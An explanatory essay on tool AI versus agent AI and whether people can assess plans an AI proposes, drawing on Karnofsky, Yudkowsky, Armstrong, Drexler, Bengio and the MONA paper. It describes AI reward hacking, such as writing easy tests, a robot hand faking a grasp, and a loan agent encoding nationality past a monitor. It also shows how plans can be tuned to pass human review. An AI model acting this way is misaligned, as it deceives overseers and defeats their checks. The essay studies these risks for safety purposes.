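# Tool AI and the limits of human understanding: when people can no longer assess the plans an AI proposes

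## What is a tool AI, and what does it mean to assess a plan?

A tool AI is an AI that works out plans or answers and reports them to people, who decide what to do and do it themselves. An agent, by contrast, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out itself. Writers on AI safety have argued about the difference since the early 2010s, because a tool seems to offer a simple protection. However capable the AI is, nobody acts on its plan until a person has looked at it and agreed. How well this works depends on how well the person can judge the plan.

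Discussions of tool AI usually start with a 2012 essay by Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In it he criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute expected that people would one day build an AI far more capable than themselves, and that it would act to maximise a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome. It therefore thought the urgent task was to find a utility function that would be safe to maximise. Karnofsky objected that the institute had assumed from the outset that the AI would be an agent.

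Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as two short sets of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, such as minutes saved or patients cured, given the existing data D. An agent then executes A. A tool instead summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions also score well. Programmers can choose either second step if they can separate it from the calculation, and he thought that nearly all existing software allowed this.

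### Google Maps and a few lines of code

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by such things as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. Karnofsky had argued over the same example the year before in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype who took the institute's worries seriously (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). In those emails, Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you somehow hook the car up to it, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

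Letting an AI carry out its own plans has turned out to be quite tempting. By September 2026 Waymo's driverless taxis served 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone they completed 1,528,823 rides that month, by the regulator's figures (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The passenger names a destination, and the car works out a route and drives it. A commenter on *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) remarked that developers were also turning chatbots into agents as fast as they could, because there was money in it. Karnofsky himself had grown less confident in tool AI by 2016. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, might make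 effective agents easier to build than effective tools, though he still saw some potential in tools.

The emails with Tallinn also contain the most exact description of a tool AI that Karnofsky gave. It is a piece of pseudocode, a program sketched for human readers. Slightly condensed, it runs:

```
U = scoring rule built from the user's request
for each action a in the list of possible actions:
    outcome = predict(a, D)
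    if U(outcome) beats the best score so far, keep a
report(the action kept)
```

In mathematical notation the lines before the last compute a* = argmax U(predict(a, D)), the action whose predicted outcome scores highest.

The first line turns a request into a scoring rule. If a driver asks to reach the airport by nine without paying tolls, the rule must score routes higher for arriving by nine and lower for using toll roads. Karnofsky assumed that this component would interpret a speaker's wishes about as well as a person does.

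The program loops through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, and then does the routine work of scoring the outcomes and keeping the best. The list of actions is fixed, and so is the data, though there is more of it than any human could process. Fixing the data matters because a program that went looking for more would already be acting in the world. Karnofsky pictured the prediction function as getting from data to predictions the way humans do, but on better hardware. He thought it was the only component that had to exceed the abilities of existing people and computers.

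The last line makes the program a tool. If "report" were replaced with "execute", the program would be an agent. Karnofsky wanted "report" to open an interface like the Google Maps display, where a user could explore the consequences of the chosen action. The interface would break the action into parts and show predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

Tallinn worried most about the prediction function. Nearly all the system's intelligence sits there, and he compared it to a rug with potential problems swept under it. He also asked whether someone could turn the tool into an agent by adding a simple loop that keeps querying it and acting on the replies. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely". The exchange gave much less attention to the reporting step, even though it is a reviewer's main view of the plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's leading theorist,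 later included that step in his criticisms.

### Tool, oracle and agent

An oracle is an AI confined to answering questions, which makes it sound like a tool, and in 2011 Karnofsky called his own program a form of oracle. Tallinn thought it had to be either "an oracle in disguise" or a narrow AI, safe only because it fell well short of people in some crucial ability. From Karnofsky's answers, he at first thought the narrow AI more likely. By 2012 Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles, because the oracles he had read about were agents. They either had dangerous goals and were locked in a box, or had been carefully built to want to answer helpfully. His tool would have no wants and would calculate and then display the results because those were its instructions. He saw no reason to expect trickery from such a program.

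The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed these terms in his book *Superintelligence*. In the summary given by *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), an oracle might be a tool that is not agent-like, or a rational agent that can act only through its answers. Bostrom defined a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", a phrase that readers criticised in the discussion under *Superintelligence 16* (2014). One objected that even Google Maps can be described as having a goal, which is to arrange the pixels on a screen to represent the shortest route, regardless of anything else.

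A more useful version of this dispute appears in the comments on Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012). One reader argued that an oracle has a goal beyond the current question, which is to answer well in general, and so has a motive to meddle, whereas a tool only reports which plans score highest on P. Another asked what P measures, which is the crucial question. If a route planner scores each route by how long it would take to drive, the driver's reaction to the screen doesn't affect the score. But if it scores what it displays by how soon the driver will actually arrive after seeing it, that reaction counts. A program that searches for high scores will then favour whatever routes and descriptions the driver is likely to accept, even if nobody designed it to persuade.

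A tool and a goal-seeking oracle differ in their scoring rule, and a user can't tell which one a program is from the fact that it only displays things. A commenter on *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* raised the related objection that speaking to someone is a way of acting.

### From a route to a city's transport plan

For example, a driver must be at the airport by nine. The program displays a *plan*, a set of steps proposed to bring about a stated result. This plan is to drive twelve minutes on local streets, fifteen on the ring road and thirteen on the airport road, arriving at 8.40. The driver is the *reviewer*, the person who decides whether the plan goes ahead. To *assess* the plan is to judge, before anyone carries it out, whether its results would be acceptable. This involves more than checking the arrival time. The driver may know that the ring road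 floods in heavy rain, or may need to stop at a pharmacy, and the scoring rule may have missed both.

*Verification* is narrower and establishes that a plan meets a stated test. Anyone, or a second program, can check that the three roads connect and that the times add up to forty minutes without knowing why this route beat the others. The check won't reveal that the pharmacy is missing, because nobody included it in the test.

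*Understanding* a plan means being able to predict its important results and explain why they follow. A driver who understands a route can tell you that leaving half an hour later would put the car in school traffic on the ring road, and that the trip would then take an hour. This working definition is adequate for routes, but it is less clear whether anyone can give a general one.

Finally, a plan is *decomposable* if someone can split it into parts, assess each part separately, and combine the results into a sound judgement of the whole. The route is nearly decomposable. Its total time is t₁ + t₂ + t₃, and one extra car hardly changes the traffic on any of the three roads, so the driver can assess each leg separately and add up the results.

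Now suppose a city council asks a much more capable program for a transport plan, and gets back two hundred changes to signals, bus lanes, fares and one-way streets that will together shorten the average commute by a fifth. The council is the reviewer. Its engineers can verify the commute figure in a traffic simulation, but the figure may be right even if the plan reaches it by ruining the night bus service. The councillors probably don't understand the plan, and they can't judge the changes one at a time, because the time on each road now depends on how many people use it, which depends on all the other changes. Closing Mill Street might do little harm because its traffic would move to Bridge Street, and vice versa, so a councillor who considered each closure alone would vote for both, even though that would leave the traffic with neither street to use.

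Real traffic behaves this way. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) examined how carbon dioxide emissions change as more drivers follow the advice of navigation services. At busy hours, the advice mostly lowers emissions when few drivers follow it, but the benefit shrinks or disappears once the share of drivers following it passes a threshold that differs between services. Each of those drivers may still have had good reason to approve the suggested route.

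In ten large American cities, Google Research altered the Google Maps algorithm to favor alternative routes with similar travel times, drawing some trips away from preselected stretches of road. Coordinating even a small fraction of trips measurably raised driving speeds and cut emissions across the city. A driver could assess the suggested route without learning anything about the plan for the city. Years earlier, a commenter on *Superintelligence 16* had imagined a service of this kind and wondered how it would explain itself.

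### Judges and executors

In Karnofsky's scheme, people judge the AI's plan and, if they accept it, carry it out themselves. People could also judge a plan and leave the AI to carry it out. Bostrom describes an agent he calls a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next one. Grace notes that a genie might have a preview function that describes what it is going to do before it does it.

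| System | Who judges the plan beforehand | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A person | A person |
| Genie with a preview | A person | The AI |
| Agent without a preview | Nobody | The AI |
| Tool whose user follows it blindly | Nobody | A person |

The bottom row is the troubling one. People who carry out a plan themselves have some protection, because they can stop halfway. Armstrong imagines a plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on through the human race. An agent could carry out the whole list, but people would stop after a name or two, whatever the plan's summary had promised them. This protection works only when the harm shows early and people can tell what the steps do. Armstrong expected the plans of a very capable tool to read more like instructions to run an algorithm, fund a certain laboratory, email a politician or type a string of commands. People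 could do all of that without knowing what it would lead to.

A commenter on Karnofsky's 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* used the map example to make the same distinction. The commenter argued that following driving directions is probably fine, but that a person who follows "big and complicated plans for something important" without understanding them could unknowingly take over the world for the AI.

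If people carry out an AI's plans without judging them, the tool is much like an agent, only slower. If people judge the plans and the AI carries them out, a reviewer can still reject a harmful one, provided the AI does what it described. Safety therefore depends mainly on people's judgment. Keep The Future Human, a site that argues against building superintelligence, compares a tool to a chainsaw and contrasts it with a pet tiger, because a tool isn't unsafe by nature, though that doesn't make it safe. A chainsaw's safety depends a good deal on whether the person holding it can see what it is about to cut, just as a tool AI's depends on whether people can assess its plans.

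Three questions follow. What does a person's judgement add when a calculation has already picked out the best-scoring plan? Can people still exercise that judgement when plans become too complex for anyone to grasp, as the council's may already be? If not, can they build the AI to make its plans understandable to them?

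## What is the case for keeping AI in the role of a tool?

Karnofsky's case for tools started from the software people already had in 2012. Google Search, Apple's assistant Siri and the chess program Rybka all computed a result and showed it to the user. Watson, the IBM program that had beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers on air, but its operators could just as well have had it list its best guesses with a score for each. He expected a general AI to work in much the same way, and thought a tool "ought to be our default picture" of one.

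He expected that tools would make mistakes. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it has no motive to hide the mistake, so the user has a fair chance of catching it. A driver in San Francisco who asks for Portland and gets a route to Maine will notice the 3,000 miles, type "Oregon" and lose ten seconds. An agent with the same misunderstanding would already have started driving to Maine. One reader of his essay thought the main attraction of the idea was that designers can see a tool's errors one at a time and correct them, whereas a powerful agent's first serious error could end their chance to make corrections.

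A tool also has the advantage of doing nothing between questions. A program trying to keep the world in some state has a reason to stop people from switching it off and to acquire money or computing power, because both would help it succeed. Karnofsky's tool calculates only when someone asks, so it has no such reason. In 2011 Tallinn wondered whether the tool's owner would simply ask it for better source code. Karnofsky replied that he would want superweapons and medical advances first, and that a tool could easily be clever enough to produce those without knowing how to make itself more intelligent in general. If it did propose new code, someone would still have to install it. Karnofsky also hoped such a tool would think about safe agents well enough to make the institute's earlier work on them unnecessary.

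### Many services instead of one mind

Karnofsky's tool is still a single program that can plan anything. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) that very capable AI needn't take that form. Companies produce AI by doing research and development, and they sell systems that perform particular tasks. As AI takes over more tasks, including more of the work of developing AI, progress speeds up across many systems without any program having to rewrite itself. If this continues long enough, the services on offer cover nearly everything people want done, including building new services. Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services. People could still order an agent as one product among many, but they wouldn't need one to get the benefits of general intelligence.

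His example of a safe service that might become superhuman is translation. A translation system may draw on enormous knowledge of the world, but it uses that knowledge only to translate.

Drexler also had an answer to the problem of programs shaping their advice so that people will accept it. Suppose a client accepts a plan with probability p, and the plan is worth V if the client carries it out and nothing if the client refuses. A program built to get results will pick the plan with the highest pV, while one built to rate plans on the assumption that the client follows them will pick the plan with the highest V.

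Say a transport plan worth 10 has a 30 percent chance of getting through the council, and a blander plan worth 6 has a 90 percent chance. The program that maximises expected results recommends the bland plan, because 0.9 × 6 is 5.4 and 0.3 × 10 is only 3. It could also raise its expected result by making either plan sound better than it is. The program that ranks plans only by V recommends the plan worth 10 and gains nothing by overselling it. Drexler warned that competition might still favour AI with an appealing message. He also worried that the cheap, capable services in his own model could help people with bad intentions and make dangerous agents easier to build.

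After large language models arrived, Drexler proposed a division of labour he called open agency. One AI system proposes plans, others look for flaws and estimate consequences, and people choose. More AI systems then carry out the chosen plan one step at a time, and people can revise it as results come in. The same language model can fill most of these roles if given different instructions, so adding a critic takes some computing time instead of another person's salary. Each job is short and begins with no memory of earlier ones, so a model has little opportunity to pursue an aim of its own across jobs. Because no decision depends heavily on a single proposal or evaluation, Drexler thought people could take on ambitious projects with models that usually do roughly what people want but sometimes get it badly wrong.

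Drexler took the success of language models as proof that intelligence doesn't have to come with goals, since a model in its raw state has learned only to predict the next piece of text. But he also saw that human writing contains many scheming and power-hungry characters, some of them AIs, and that a model trained on it can imitate any of them. Long-term memory also weakens the arrangement of separate jobs, because a model can then carry information from one job to the next.

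### A scientist with no goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants to take the goals out altogether. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world and doesn't act in it. One part produces theories to account for the data. Another part answers questions by consulting all the theories at once, giving more weight to those that the evidence supports. In symbols, the probability of an answer y to a question x, given data D, is

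P(y | x, D) = Σ P(θ | D) · P(y | x, θ)

where the sum runs over the theories θ. Suppose the council asks whether its plan would cost the night buses a tenth of their passengers. One theory of why people ride at night, which the data make 70 percent likely, puts the chance at 10 percent. A rival theory, which the data make 30 percent likely, puts it at 80 percent. The answer is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 31 percent. A system that relied on its favourite theory would have given the council a figure of 10 percent, with no hint of the disagreement.

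Bengio and his colleagues propose this system as a research assistant and as a guardrail for agents that other people build anyway. The guardrail estimates the probability that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. This would be useful, but it lacks the defining feature of Karnofsky's tool, because no person judges the individual action. The loop that Tallinn described to Karnofsky could also turn the question-answering system into an agent.

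### What Aguirre would ban

All of these designs are voluntary. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to set and enforce a limit. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes prohibiting AI that combines autonomy, generality and greater-than-human intelligence. He would allow systems with one of these features, or with two if they are handled with great care. He accepts auction-bidding bots, which are autonomous, small language models, which are general, and the Go program AlphaGo, which was superhuman at one game. On the essay's website, he says he would also allow capable, general oracles that only answer questions.

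A tool in this sense can act without a person approving each plan, as an auction bot does when it bids. Aguirre wants people to keep making the important decisions, and he wants anyone who builds a partly autonomous system to guarantee its limits. By a guarantee he means a probability of something happening and a reason to believe that figure, much as engineers in other safety-critical fields calculate and publish the average time between failures. Keep The Future Human lists four measures for keeping AI a tool. Governments would track the computing power used for AI, cap it by law, impose strict liability on developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems, and set safety standards that get stricter as systems get more powerful.

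He returned to the subject in May 2026 with a series of essays, *A Better Path for AI*. According to the notes to the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he describes companies as racing to capture people's attention and emotional attachment, automate their work and build superintelligence. He wants them to build tools for particular purposes instead, with limits on access, guardrails outside the AI and legal liability. *The biggest AI companies are racing to replace humans* (Donline, 2026) reposts the launch text, which promises an "autonomy-responsibility framework" to make controllable tools a better business than autonomous agents.

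Aguirre admits that people would wait longer for cures, and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that if superintelligence turns out to offer something that tools can't, people can build it later, once they know how to do so safely, whereas a disaster caused by haste might leave nobody to try again.

That argument appeals to people who wouldn't support a permanent ban. Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that commissioned a detailed scenario of a tool AI future, found that nearly every expert it interviewed preferred such a future, "at least for the near term". One of the organisers later said that they mostly saw it as an interim solution. The 13 contributors included Aguirre, so they weren't a random sample. When a commenter polled readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, one of the 39 votes was for banning agents.

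The word "tool" has come to cover a good deal by now:

| Proposal | What it leaves room for | What its author wants to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool | Plans of any kind, for people to carry out | A program that carries out its own plans |
| Drexler's services | Superhuman systems for bounded tasks, some of them agents | Dependence on one general agent with open-ended goals |
| Drexler's open agency | AI that proposes, criticises and carries out plans | AI that chooses between the plans |
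| Bengio's Scientist AI | Theories, probabilities and a veto over other AIs' actions | An AI with goals of its own |
| Aguirre's tool AI | Systems with one or two of autonomy, generality and superhuman ability | All three together |

### Why tools turn into agents

People would rather be at their destination without having driven there than get directions. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, built a long argument on this observation in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016. Likewise, an investor has no use for excellent advice about which stock to buy for the next few microseconds and would much prefer a machine that made the money.

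Part of Branwen's argument is about speed. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to dominate. If human review takes up a share h of the total time, then making the AI s times faster makes the whole process

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster, which can never exceed 1/h. Suppose an AI needs nine days to draw up a transport plan and the council's engineers need one day to review it. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, its nine days shrink to about two hours, and the whole job takes a little over a day. Nearly all of that is now review, and the obvious way to go faster still is to drop it. The council can probably live with the delay, but a high-frequency trading firm can't. Branwen also mentions the US Air Force, which struggled to hire enough people to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that the pressure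 was turning those it had into rubber stamps.

People may also stop adding anything to the AI's work. In advanced chess, a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters picked among moves the program suggested, and their choices still helped a great deal. According to Branwen, from about 2007 the human partner's mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly prepare the openings. Chess favours his argument, though, because everybody agrees on what counts as winning. An engineer who reviews a transport plan may know something about the night buses that wasn't included in the plan's score.

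Branwen's more surprising claim is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at next. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest toxic dose of a drug among 1,000 possible doses. If it has to choose all its tests in advance, it must test every dose to be sure of the answer, but if it can choose each test after seeing the last result, it can start in the middle, halve the range each time and finish in ten tests. Branwen finds this advantage at every level, from networks that concentrate on the important parts of an input, to programs that pick their own training examples, to systems that run experiments. He also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has learned when to hold back, because an agent can always behave like a tool by only reporting.

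Much of this is compatible with a tool, however. A route planner that decides which streets to study in detail still only shows somebody a map. The conflict begins when the program acts to collect new data, say by sending cars down a side street to time them. Even then, a person could approve the experiment first, though this would be somewhat slower. The proof is also about the best possible systems, while Karnofsky was worried about flawed ones, in which an agent's extra freedom is a disadvantage.

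### How the prediction turned out

In 2023 a forum user compared how well Karnofsky's and Branwen's predictions had held up. The user credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, since the new chatbots answered questions and left readers to decide what to do with the answers. But in the end, the rush to turn those chatbots into agents seemed to favour Branwen's prediction.

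Another participant pointed out that these weren't quite the agents people had feared. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had illustrated the danger with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, whose only goal is to fill a cauldron. Because the broom maximises the probability that the cauldron is full, it keeps pouring until it floods the room, and it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it. Language models mostly understood such requests as a person would, so a robot running on one would probably fill the cauldron and stop. That weakens one reason for preferring tools, the fear that any agent would take its instructions to absurd lengths, though the same participant thought worries about deception and power-seeking remained valid.

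By late 2026 AI companies were selling their leading models as agents and using them as agents themselves. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code the company added in September, according to a securities filing that Infobae described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. AI also writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of the changes, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

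So Branwen was right about who would do the work. People still review it, as Karnofsky envisioned, at least in software, though it's less clear that they can keep up. According to Anthropic's filing, the code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level. An engineer who could once read through a day's code in half an hour would now need more than 22 hours.

### Can anyone hold the line?

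In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, the economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) reject the idea that AI inherently favours automation. They blame the bias towards it partly on economic incentives and partly on the culture of computer science, and want more research on AI that makes teams of people more capable. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* likewise treats an agent's autonomy as a design choice separate from its capability, and proposes that an outside body issue certificates describing how an agent behaves.

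People sometimes choose not to build a technology they could build. In 2012, one reader of Karnofsky's essay argued that AI agents were inevitable, and another replied that nobody had made a cobalt bomb, as far as anyone knew. The second reader conceded that a bomb requires political will and a lot of infrastructure, whereas an agent might one day require only a computer and the knowledge of how to write it.

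Even if everyone who buys AI prefers an agent to a tool, they may all end up worse off. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues this in *Two models for agentic AI*, published in Gulf Times, with the example of two companies haggling over a price. Few people have the nerve to refuse every compromise, and those who do get a bad reputation. A company can train an AI to refuse every time, and a seller with no other customers may have to give in to it. Once both sides have such agents, neither gives way, and deals that would have helped both can fall through. An AI that only advises might recommend the same hard line, but a person would have to decide to take it.

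Aguirre would use liability to make agents less profitable compared with tools. Suppose an agent saves a company $10 million a year compared with a tool, but has a 1 percent chance each year of doing $2 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year, so a company that has to pay for all of it will prefer the tool. But a company worth $500 million can lose only that much, which makes its expected loss $5 million a year, so it will choose the agent. Liability therefore works worst for the largest disasters, which is a good reason to want hard caps and safety standards as well, as Aguirre does.

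Europe has been moving the other way. AIhub reported in August 2026 that the European Union had withdrawn its planned AI Liability Directive. A proposal to amend the EU's AI Act has also pushed meaningful enforcement back to 2027 or 2028, while companies deploy more and more agents.

Drexler argued that oversight need not be slow, because people can guide and monitor AI research from outside without approving every step, though he thought real-world applications raised different concerns. He also saw little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI, since a board that meets monthly loses little by taking another day to think.

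*Supervised delegation* is a halfway position that accepts that people will want AI to act. A tool with a fixed menu of functions can't do everything people ask of a general assistant, and nobody who wants an AI to run a business for a month wants to specify each step. So the AI acts, but only on request and within the task, and it has no aim that outlasts the job. If its user asks for a cheap flight to Lisbon, it books one, but it doesn't also cancel an overpriced-looking hotel, even if that would have pleased the user. If the user tells it not to do something, it obeys, whatever it has concluded about what the user would really want.

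Users supervise the AI by reporting when it oversteps or misunderstands them. Developers use these reports in further training, and can penalise even a helpful action that nobody asked for. It is much easier to notice that an assistant has cancelled a hotel booking than to predict what two hundred traffic changes will do to a city over ten years.

Enforcing the limits of a task helps less with checking the work done within them, because a person still has to tell good results from results that only look good. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had people judge a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people watching.

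## Why does a tool AI's usefulness depend on people understanding its plans?

The people who judged the robot hand watched it move and still approved of a grasp that hadn't happened. A council that reviews a transport plan has a harder job, because none of the plan has been carried out yet. If the council rejects the parts it doesn't understand, it gets only the improvements its engineers can understand, however much better the program could do. If it accepts those parts on trust, its vote does little to protect the city, because it would have approved a bad plan too.

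The main difficulty for tool AI is that a tool is most valuable when it finds plans people couldn't have found themselves, but people are likely to have the most trouble judging those plans.

### A chess move and a protein

Yudkowsky gave two examples of the problem in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky. In one, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue tells a player that they will lose the game unless they move a pawn, and the player asks why. A chess coach would give a reason, but Deep Blue has only a tree of billions of move sequences and a formula that rates the position at the end of each. A typical chess position allows about 35 legal moves, so looking just three moves ahead for each side produces 35⁶ sequences, or about 1.8 billion. Reading them at one per second would take 58 years.

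In the other example, an AI reports that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. For this to be true, the sequence has to yield a chain that folds into a particular shape, the folded protein has to act against the tumour, and the patient has to recover without suffering other harm. Yudkowsky pointed out that people couldn't confirm even the claim about folding. A laboratory could make the protein and test it, and tests can sometimes substitute for understanding, but a doctor who approves the treatment before those tests is trusting the AI.

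Trusting a plan without understanding it is less risky in games, where everybody agrees on what counts as winning. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training AI, gives the example of AlphaGo. Its "Move 37" against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who saw only after the game that it was brilliant. When a traffic plan baffles experts, they can't tell from their confusion alone whether the plan is brilliant or scores well only because the scoring rule left something out.

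Yudkowsky later generalized the dilemma in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster that MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) published in 2022. He argues that an AI whose plans people can fully understand in advance "is much weaker than humans in that domain". A plan that achieves something people can't do today must rely on something they don't know, even if that is only the fact that its steps lead to the result. He compares such a plan to the design of an air conditioner shown to someone in the thirteenth century. Even with perfectly accurate drawings, that person wouldn't see why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physics that nobody knew then.

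People can usefully review some plans that are better than their own, so the rule is too strong if it means they can't. Yudkowsky asks for knowledge of all the effects, which nobody has even for a new bus lane. Following a plan is also often easier than finding it. A student can follow in an afternoon a proof that took years to discover, and a patient teacher could probably have explained to the thirteenth-century reader why gases cool as they expand. So a tool can be very useful to people who understand every plan they approve, as long as it proposes plans they couldn't have thought of but can follow once someone explains them. The dilemma starts when they can't follow the plans even with an explanation, and a program that keeps improving will eventually produce such plans while its reviewers' abilities stay much the same.

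### What a reviewer's approval is worth

In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought a good deal about what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions, but hadn't made much progress on stating it precisely. As an illustration, suppose a program proposes 900 good plans and 100 bad ones, and a reviewer approves 95 percent of the good plans and 20 percent of the bad ones. That lets through 855 good plans and 20 bad ones, so review reduces the share of bad plans from 10 percent to about 2.3 percent.

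In general, if a fraction g of the plans are good, and the reviewer passes a fraction a of the good ones and b of the bad ones, then

P(good | approved) = ga / (ga + (1 − g)b)

Before review, the odds that a plan is good are 9 to 1. Approval multiplies these odds by a/b = 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, raising them to about 43 to 1.

Now suppose the plans become so complex that the reviewer can't tell bad ones from good ones and approves 95 percent of both. The ratio a/b is then 1. The reviewer approves 855 good plans and 95 bad ones, so 90 percent of the approved plans are good, the same share as without any review.

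The reviewer could respond by rejecting every plan that isn't clear. Suppose the reviewer then approves only 90 of the 900 good plans and 1 of the 100 bad ones. An approved plan is now good 98.9 percent of the time, slightly better than the 97.7 percent for the reviewer who could tell most good plans from bad. But the cautious reviewer rejects 810 good plans, while the other rejected only 45. Extra caution lowers both a and b, so the reviewer has to be able to tell good plans from bad to keep a high and b low.

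### When the program searches for approval

Now suppose the program can predict which plans the reviewer will pass. Whenever it would have offered a bad plan, it has ten bad plans to choose from, each with an independent 20 percent chance of passing. The reviewer would reject all ten about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰), so about 89 percent of the time the program can offer a bad plan that will pass. The reviewer now approves about 89 bad plans along with the 855 good ones, so an approved plan is good only 90.6 percent of the time. Review has lost nearly all its benefit, even though the reviewer is as careful and skilled as before.

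In practice, the plans' chances of passing wouldn't be independent. If all ten share a flaw that the reviewer is good at spotting, they will probably all fail. But MIRI warns that human raters make regular, predictable errors. A program that has learned a reviewer's blind spots can fit a single plan to them and doesn't need ten tries.

A council can reject a plan and ask for another without making its approvals less reliable, as long as each new plan comes from the same mix as the last. An approved plan is then still good 97.7 percent of the time, however many the council turned down first. That percentage can fall if the council's verdicts change the mix, as they do when developers use them to train the program. Developers can't easily avoid using them, because if they reward plans only for being likely to work, they may get effective plans that no decent person would carry out. But rewarding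 plans for winning approval trains the program to find whatever reviewers will approve.

### Plans that nobody wants to stop

Armstrong came to a similar conclusion in *Tools versus agents* by thinking about what happens after approval. He concedes that a tool looking for effective plans wouldn't propose the list of people to kill in his example, because a plan that people abandon doesn't reach its goal. This rules out openly monstrous plans, along with every other plan that people would want to stop in time. The remaining plans are ones people won't want to stop, at least until it is too late.

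A commenter was more hopeful, suggesting that a program that takes its operators' judgement into account might produce more reasonable plans. Both effects are possible, since operators can reject only the plans whose harm they can see.

The filter can also remove a useful warning. Armstrong notes that a list with "kill all humans" at the top would be valuable, because the designers would learn that they had given the AI the wrong idea of what they wanted, and could fix it. A program that ranks plans on the assumption that people will carry them out, as Drexler suggested, might well produce such a list. If it instead ranks plans by what people will actually carry out, it will put a more attractive plan at the top, and the designers may never learn that anything is wrong.

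Armstrong also expected many of the best-scoring plans to use the AI itself, because a superintelligent program would be one of the most powerful resources people had. Some plans might involve building another AI, and others might have people consult the tool at every stage. The tool could propose such plans without any desire for power. For example, a transport plan in which the program retimes the traffic signals every week will probably beat one with fixed timings, and the councillors would have no obvious reason to object.

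One reader complained that Armstrong had assumed an opaque AI, whereas Karnofsky seemed to have in mind a transparent and much less powerful one. Another replied that most of the available machine learning methods were already fairly opaque, apart from a few simple ones. Armstrong's argument does need the AI to be opaque, because if people could see where a harmful plan led, they would not want to start it.

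### Keeping an AI within the spotlight

Developers can also choose the cautious side of the dilemma by training an AI to use only strategies whose value people can foresee. Much research on supervising AI tries to expand the range of strategies that human experts understand. MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a training method from Farquhar and colleagues, instead tries to remove an agent's incentive to go outside that range. This makes the same trade-off as accepting only plans that make sense to a reviewer.

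In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

r(now) + expected total of r(later)

where r is the reward for each step, and later rewards may count for somewhat less. If a strange first step leads to a large reward ten steps later, training reinforces it, whether or not anyone can see why it worked. MONA maximises only

rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for the step, and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can take a long time over this estimate and ask the agent to explain itself, but mustn't look at what the step leads to. The agent can still learn long strategies, but only through steps that looked useful to the overseer.

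Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this prevents *reward hacking*, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. In one test, a version of Google's Gemini model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for valid and correct test cases, even if they covered little of the problem. Suppose thorough and easy tests both earn 0.8, but the code then earns 0.6 with thorough tests and 1.0 with easy ones. Ordinary training compares the totals, 1.4 and 1.8, and favours the easy tests. MONA compares only the rewards for the tests, which are equal, so the easy tests have no advantage. In the real experiment, the ordinary agent learned to write easy tests, and its code did badly on better tests the researchers kept back. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better code.

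Another test shows how little a reviewer might notice. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet almost all its decisions were correct, which should have been impossible if the rewritten applications had left out nationality.

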